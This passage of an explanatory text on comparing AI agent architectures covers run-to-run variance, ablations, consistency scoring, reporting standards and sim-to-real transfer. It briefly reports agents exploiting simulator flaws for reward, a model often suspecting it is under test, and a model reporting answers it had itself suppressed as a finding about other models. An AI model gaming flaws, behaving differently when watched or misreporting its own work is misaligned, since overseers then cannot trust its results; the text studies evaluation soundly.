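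Scores on a single task can vary far more from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a model that scored 0.80 on one run of an office task and 0.10 on another.

Henderson and colleagues found the same problem in reinforcement learning. They trained TRPO ten times with identical settings, changing only the *random seed*, the number that starts the program's sequence of random choices, and then divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (*p* = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be divided into two fives in 126 ways, and some look more unequal than others, so this result shows that such a difference can happen but doesn't estimate how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their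 own, used five seeds or fewer. ONA also had five runs in the pole-balancing experiment.

Liu and Han used this variation as a control. They ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was clearly better than another.

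Some pairings of scaffold and model did differ. On a larger set of tasks, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one Qwen model. On the 45 hard tasks, it scored 14 points higher than another scaffold with a DeepSeek model over two runs. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the best scaffold depends on the model, and suggests that averaging over models can hide real effects in both directions.

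Liu and Han also estimated how large a difference their tests could detect. With 45 tasks, they would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Researchers can do this calculation, called *power analysis*, before an experiment. If a small test finds no difference between two architectures, it may have had too few tasks to detect one.

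### Taking parts away

If agent A still wins after all these checks, its developers will want to credit a particular part, such as its memory. They can use an ablation, which means removing or replacing that part, to test whether it made the difference.

A good ablation tests a prediction about where the agent should get worse. If an agent's memory helps because it keeps track of hidden objects, removing it should lower scores on tasks with hidden objects and make little difference when everything stays in view. If scores fall equally on both kinds of task, the removal may just have broken the program.

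Engstrom and colleagues tested whether clipping explains PPO's success by removing it and keeping a set of extras. On the humanoid, the agent scored 831 without clipping and 806 with it, so clipping cannot have been essential there. They conclude that clipping is often no more important than the extras. On the walking robot, however, removing it lowered the score by 13%, so clipping may still be useful on some tasks.

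Removing one part at a time can mislead when parts depend on one another. The following scores, again invented, show two ways this can happen:

| | Written notes and conversation history | Map and route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 80 | 80 |
| First part only | 78 | 30 |
| Second part only | 79 | 30 |
| Neither | 20 | 30 |

The notes and the history can replace each other. Removing either one lowers the score by only one or two points, so a developer might conclude that both are useless and discard them, which would lower it by 60. The planner and the map work only together. Removing either one lowers the score by 50 points, so they appear to contribute 100 points in total when they contribute 50.

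Testing every combination solves this, but each additional part doubles the number of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of PPO's nine extras, because testing all nine would have taken too much computation. They also retuned the learning rate for each combination. Otherwise, an agent may do badly because its remaining settings were tuned to work with the part that was removed.

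The value of a part can depend on the language model too. Liu and Han cite an experiment where a package for managing long conversations nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only a little text at a time. In another, capable models did as well with a single basic tool as with a larger set. An essential component of a scaffold could therefore become unnecessary within a year.

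Some architectures are also hard to ablate. Soar would not run without its working memory, so a researcher would have to replace the memory with a smaller or less reliable one. That tests how much the quality of the memory matters, which is a narrower question than whether Soar needs it.

### Right on average or right every time

Even with identical conditions and plenty of trials, the winner can depend on whether systems are scored on average or consistent success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 18 language models. The exam has 136 families of simple questions, each with four close variants of a question such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools or a scaffold.

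The strict score is the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a family four times. If it answered *c* of its six tries at a question correctly, the chance that four tries chosen from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 tries. It is right 96% of the time on single tries, but its strict score for the family is 5/15, or 33%.

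The five leading models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly and averaged 86% on the strict score. Four of the 18 models show how the two scores can diverge:

| Model | Single tries | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points to 29.4. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon switch order, but both differences between them are well within the margin of error.

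The strict scores can't be calculated from the averages alone. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so if its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did much better because it failed a few questions almost every time and nearly always got the rest right. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it sometimes did, which are the only ones where trying again can help.

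Computing budgets also affected the strict score. At their highest reasoning-effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the older GPT-6 Astra 92.4% to 83.4%. At low effort, the older model led 80.9% to 74.3%, although that difference could be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They also cannot show whether people are more consistent than models, because the human testers never repeated a question. The testers got 91% of single tries right, on one question from each family.

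Which score to use depends on the purpose. A programmer who can check a result and run the agent again may care most about whether it ever succeeds, but someone who lets a robot carry hot soup to a patient needs it to succeed every time.

### What a fair comparison should report

Readers often cannot tell which of these causes produced a published score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A leaderboard that lists only the model does not show why the scores differ. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, found that the same model's scores had a median range of 8.6 points across five scaffolds. It therefore reports the model, the scaffold, and the set of tools and tasks together.

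Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which dates from early 2026. At a minimum, a comparison of architectures should report:

1. *The agents.* The exact version of each, including any language model and scaffold, what knowledge its builders supplied, and whether its training data could have contained the tasks.
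2. *The interface.* What each agent received and could do, who prepared the input, and the results for every workable combination of agent and input.
3. *The tuning.* Which settings the researchers tried for each agent, how many runs they spent on the search, and on which tasks.
4. *The budgets.* How much practice, computing, time and money each agent used.
5. *The trials.* How many different tasks there were, which ones were related, how many times each agent tried them, and the results of all runs, including failed ones.
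6. *The difference.* The gap between the agents with a 95% interval, calculated task by task, next to the gap between two unchanged runs of the same agent.
7. *The scoring rule.* When the researchers chose it, how it treats refusals and crashes, and how often each agent succeeded on average and on every try.
8. *The mechanism.* An ablation for any part that the researchers credit with the result, including combinations of parts that may depend on one another.

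## Does a result in a simulator hold elsewhere?

A comparison can meet every item on that list and still show only which agent did better in one simulated world. Researchers usually want to know whether the winner would also do better on other tasks, or with a real robot in a real building. They can't learn this from careful work inside a simulator, because such work doesn't show how closely the simulator resembles anything outside it.

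### The Tileworld debate

For many years, the main test for planning programs was Blocksworld, in which a program works out how to stack toy blocks. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* recounts how researchers tired of it and turned to richer test beds. One was Tileworld, a grid where a simulated robot pushes tiles into holes that appear and vanish. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) made both the robot and its world adjustable to study how an agent should divide its time between acting and reconsidering its plans. They expected the best strategy to depend on the environment.

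In 1993, Martha Pollack, Steve Hanks and Paul Cohen disagreed about the value of experiments in simulated worlds like Tileworld in *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (AI Magazine, Vol. 14 No. 4). Hanks argued that the Tileworld agents' planning method was feasible only because their world was so simple. An agent had at most four basic actions. It had complete and perfect information without any effort, it could ignore the indirect effects of its actions, and its goals hardly interfered with one another.

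Hanks, who had built a simulator called Truckworld, accepted their use but argued that a result from a simple world is useful only if it still applies without the simplifications, and that researchers have to argue that it does. Suppose an experiment shows that agents should reconsider their plans more often when the world changes quickly. In Tileworld, looking around takes no time or effort. A real robot may have to stop and turn its camera, and the delay does the most harm when the world is changing quickly. The advice could then be wrong for the robot, even though the experiment was sound.

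The case for Tileworld is that researchers must vary the speed of change and keep the rest constant to learn how speed affects a strategy, and in a real building too many things change at once. Cohen defended controlled experiments at more length in a 1995 textbook. In its section on *Ecological Validity*, the psychologists' term for whether an experiment reveals how people behave in ordinary life, two friends debate whether such experiments suit AI. Fred thinks that AI programs are too complicated for controlled experiments, which can produce only small results about one system. Abigail replies that people are complicated too, and that random sampling takes care of most of the factors an experimenter can't control directly.

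Cohen agrees with Abigail about control but shares Fred's worry about irrelevant results. *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1995) recommends starting from a research question that matters beyond the system under test, because otherwise a result generalises only by chance. For example, "When is it worth stopping to reconsider a plan?" applies to almost any agent, while "Which of these two agents gets more tiles into holes?" is of little interest outside Tileworld.

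A result that answers a good question is relevant to other worlds, but it may not hold there, so researchers still need the argument Hanks demands. They can supply part of that argument by removing one simplification at a time and checking whether the result still holds. In Tileworld, they could start by adding a penalty for each look the agent takes at the grid.

Another article in the same issue, Oren Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed testing agents in real software, such as operating systems and databases, instead of invented worlds. Experiments in real software are fairly cheap, and the environment is not a simplified copy of something else. Many tests of language-model agents now work this way. The approach is less useful for finding out whether a robot can do a physical task, such as carrying a tray upstairs.

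### When the simulator leaves out the hard part

Tests of whether AI agents can do AI research are a recent example of Hanks's problem. Most use tasks where success is easy to verify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that researchers often can't tell at first whether an idea has worked, so they have to choose promising hypotheses, backtrack and try unusual approaches. This weakens the conclusion some people drew from agents' progress on the easily verified tasks, that AI would soon be able to improve itself.

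To include this difficulty, the researchers worked with the people who wrote two unpublished papers and gave agents the same research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the agents failed in the part of research that the easier tests omit, which is where Hanks would have looked for a failure.

The omission doesn't have to affect all designs equally. A simulator that pauses while agents think, for example, favours slow ones.

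### When the tasks suit one design

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On mathematics alone, GPT-6 Astra sets a record of 170. On software engineering, it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Testing only software engineering would therefore reverse the overall ranking, though neither ranking would be wrong.

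A test's format can also favour one design over another. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the general-purpose test platforms that had recently appeared and found that most exchange observations, actions and rewards with the agent. Almost any task can fit this format, but it suits reinforcement learners best. This may have helped the Q-learner against ONA in Beikmohammadi's comparison.

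Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, has too few games and that this led to overspecialised agents. Adding games helps only if they differ in ways that matter. Someone also has to decide how much each kind of task should count, just as someone has to choose the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula.

### When an agent exploits a flaw

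In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps so that the seekers couldn't climb in. The seekers then learned to get on top of a loose box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator, unlike the real world, let an agent on top of a box push itself along without touching the floor, and the box it gripped moved with it.

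Training can encourage an agent to exploit flaws in the simulator, since it strengthens whatever earns reward and exploiting one may be the easiest way to earn it. This can distort a comparison between architectures, because the design that searches most thoroughly is the most likely to find a flaw, and may therefore win by a wide margin that disappears outside the simulator.

An agent may outscore others by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, and researchers could not detect this from the scores alone. They can watch recordings of the winning runs, or repeat the comparison in a second simulator with different physics code. If the agent loses its lead in the second simulator, it probably relied on something peculiar to the first.

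Some language models pose a related problem even when the software has no flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Do simulated rankings match real ones?

Robotics researchers can check a simulator by running the same trained controllers, called *policies*, in the simulator and on a real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) stresses that these paired measurements, not realistic graphics, show whether a simulator is useful.

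*SimFoundry* (2026) uses two measures of agreement. The *Pearson correlation* shows how closely simulated scores rise and fall with real ones, with 1 for a perfect straight-line relation. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) penalises mistakes in the order. For each policy *i*, the researchers find every policy *j* that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in score among these pairs. They then average over all *n* policies:

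MMRV = (1/*n*) × Σ maxⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|, counting only wrongly ordered pairs

where *x*ᵢ is the real score of policy *i*. A policy with no wrongly ordered partner adds zero.

An invented example shows why one measure isn't enough:

| | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 70% |
| Policy B | 70% | 80% |
| Policy C | 40% | 40% |
| Policy D | 10% | 10% |

The wrong policy ranks first in the simulator, despite a high correlation of 0.97. The MMRV is (10 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4, or 5 percentage points. A high correlation can come mainly from the gap between good and bad policies, while people who compare architectures often care most about small differences among the best ones.

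Recent studies generally report good agreement between simulated and real results. *WorldComposer* (2026) compared four types of policy on three tasks, at several levels of difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates. The policies also ranked similarly in both settings. Part of the correlation may come from the levels of difficulty, because making a task harder lowers both success rates, even if the simulator doesn't reliably show which policies are better.

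*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) tested whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as reality. It compared two policies on a cup, a roll of tape and a pen in each of three scenes, which made nine comparisons. In eight of them, the policy that did better in the simulator also did better in reality. Random guessing would get at least eight of nine right only about 2% of the time. However, all nine comparisons used the same two policies. If one of them was better nearly everywhere, a simulator that always favoured it would also have done well.

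In the ninth comparison, the first policy succeeded in 40% of real attempts and 37.5% of simulated ones, while the second succeeded in 35% of real attempts and 73.75% of simulated ones. The five-point difference between the policies in real attempts is small and could be luck. It is more worrying that the second policy's success rate was more than twice as high in the simulator, and a researcher without a real robot could not have detected this from the simulated scores.

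Other studies used learned world models like Genie 3. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in such a model, used the language model GPT-4o to judge their success, and obtained a ranking close to that of RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. Agreement improved as the number of trials grew. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing on a high-end chip. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, though policies scored slightly higher in the simulator. Each test began from one of 20 starting positions like those in the simulator's training data, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenes. *PolaRiS* (2025) tested policies in six unfamiliar environments, each with a real and a simulated version, and also found strong agreement between the two.

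The choice of simulator still matters a great deal. *BWM* (2026) compares how well six learned simulators reproduce the results of a conventional one, RoboTwin, for the same five policies. The correlations range from 0.483 to 0.986. They measure agreement between simulators, not with reality. The five policies are also versions of one policy with deliberately different levels of skill, so they should be fairly easy to rank.

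Few simulator results are checked in the real world because the work is laborious. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) explains that a researcher would have to physically rebuild each simulated scene with the same textures and camera positions. Its own check covered one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and a third failed in both. That is reassuring, but it can't show whether the simulator would rank the two successful policies correctly.

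All these results concern robots handling objects in simulators built to copy real scenes. They give a researcher good reason to trust a large simulated lead in similar conditions, and less reason to trust a small one. They don't justify expecting an architecture that wins in Tileworld or an ARC-AGI-3 game to win in a hospital, because neither world copies a real place. For results from such worlds, the only check is whether the winning architecture also wins at other tasks.

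### From benchmarks to office work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models on work that its own employees do, such as planning research and designing graphics. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on the work tasks, which were graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

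*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round, suggests why performance on benchmarks and performance in real work can differ. It notes that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for them. Real work also requires judgement about what a result means. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Claude Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, crammed too much information into a chart.

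A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements on a checklist. Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as 65% of the way to automation. The easier requirements may account for most of the points. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the set of tasks gets harder as models improve.

The 17-point gap doesn't show which model is better at work in general, because Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation with its own standards. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they judged it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government. An employer deciding between the two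 models would learn more from testing them on its own tasks than from either ranking.

### What a simulator can do better than the real world

Simulators are better at refuting claims of generality than at proving them. If someone claims that an agent can handle any maze, a single fair maze where it consistently fails disproves the claim, even if that maze is artificial and the agent has succeeded in a thousand others.

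In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score rapidly from behind. Researchers built an adjustable copy of the game and found that an agent trained with PPO was good at making only one specific tunnel. An agent that digs a tunnel may therefore only seem to have discovered the strategy. Testing this in the ordinary version of the game would have taken a lot of extra work.

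However, the failure must come from the agent itself. If a NARS agent fails because the translation of the maze leaves out a wall, the experiment shows only that the translation is faulty. A researcher can guard against this by first checking that the agent solves an easier maze through the same interface.

Simulators also make it easier to isolate a cause. Hammer did this by removing the "stop" action from Pong. In a factory, it is much harder to change one thing without disturbing others.

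Simulators are also good for testing rare and dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs in front of a delivery robot once in 10,000 trips. To observe 30 such events, researchers would need about 300,000 real trips and would have to put children at risk. In a simulator, every run can begin with the child stepping out. If the robot hits the simulated child in 2% of runs, the estimated risk is 0.02/10,000, or one collision in 500,000 trips.

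That estimate depends on how often children really run out and how they move when they do, and the simulator can't supply either. Their movement is a particular weakness because researchers have the least real data about the rarest events, so they have the least ability to check the simulation in the cases that matter most. If the robot does badly, they should still keep it off the street until they understand why, but a good result is weaker evidence that it is safe.

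### Unseen worlds and predictions in advance

A simulator result is better evidence about other tasks if researchers hold some worlds back until development is over. This also limits the effect of developers' experience with the test worlds. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report general agreement at a 2016 workshop that tests should include tasks a system did not encounter in training. Speakers also wanted to know whether a system can combine old skills in new ways. For example, an agent that learned to open doors in some worlds and carry boxes in others might have to carry a box through a closed door.

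The conclusions a held-out test supports depend on how researchers chose the worlds. If they draw 50 mazes at random from a generator and agent A beats agent B in 40 of them, A will probably win in most of the generator's other mazes. The result is only weak evidence about which agent would do better in warehouses, because the sample included none. Worlds from another team's simulator are a harder test, because they are less likely to share the original's simplifications and flaws.

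To go further, researchers need to explain why A won and make a prediction that could prove the explanation wrong. They should write the prediction down before the new test, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any result afterwards. Eberding and colleagues made this kind of prediction about AERA.

Suppose A won in a grid world, and its developers think it won because it remembers hidden objects. Before testing both agents in a simulated warehouse, they could predict that A will lead by at least ten points when boxes move behind shelves and by less than three when everything stays in view. If both predictions hold, the developers have some reason to expect the same pattern with a real robot, provided the robot can see and grasp the boxes. If A leads by ten points in both conditions, it may still be the better agent, but its memory can't be the whole reason, and the developers don't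 yet know where else it will win.
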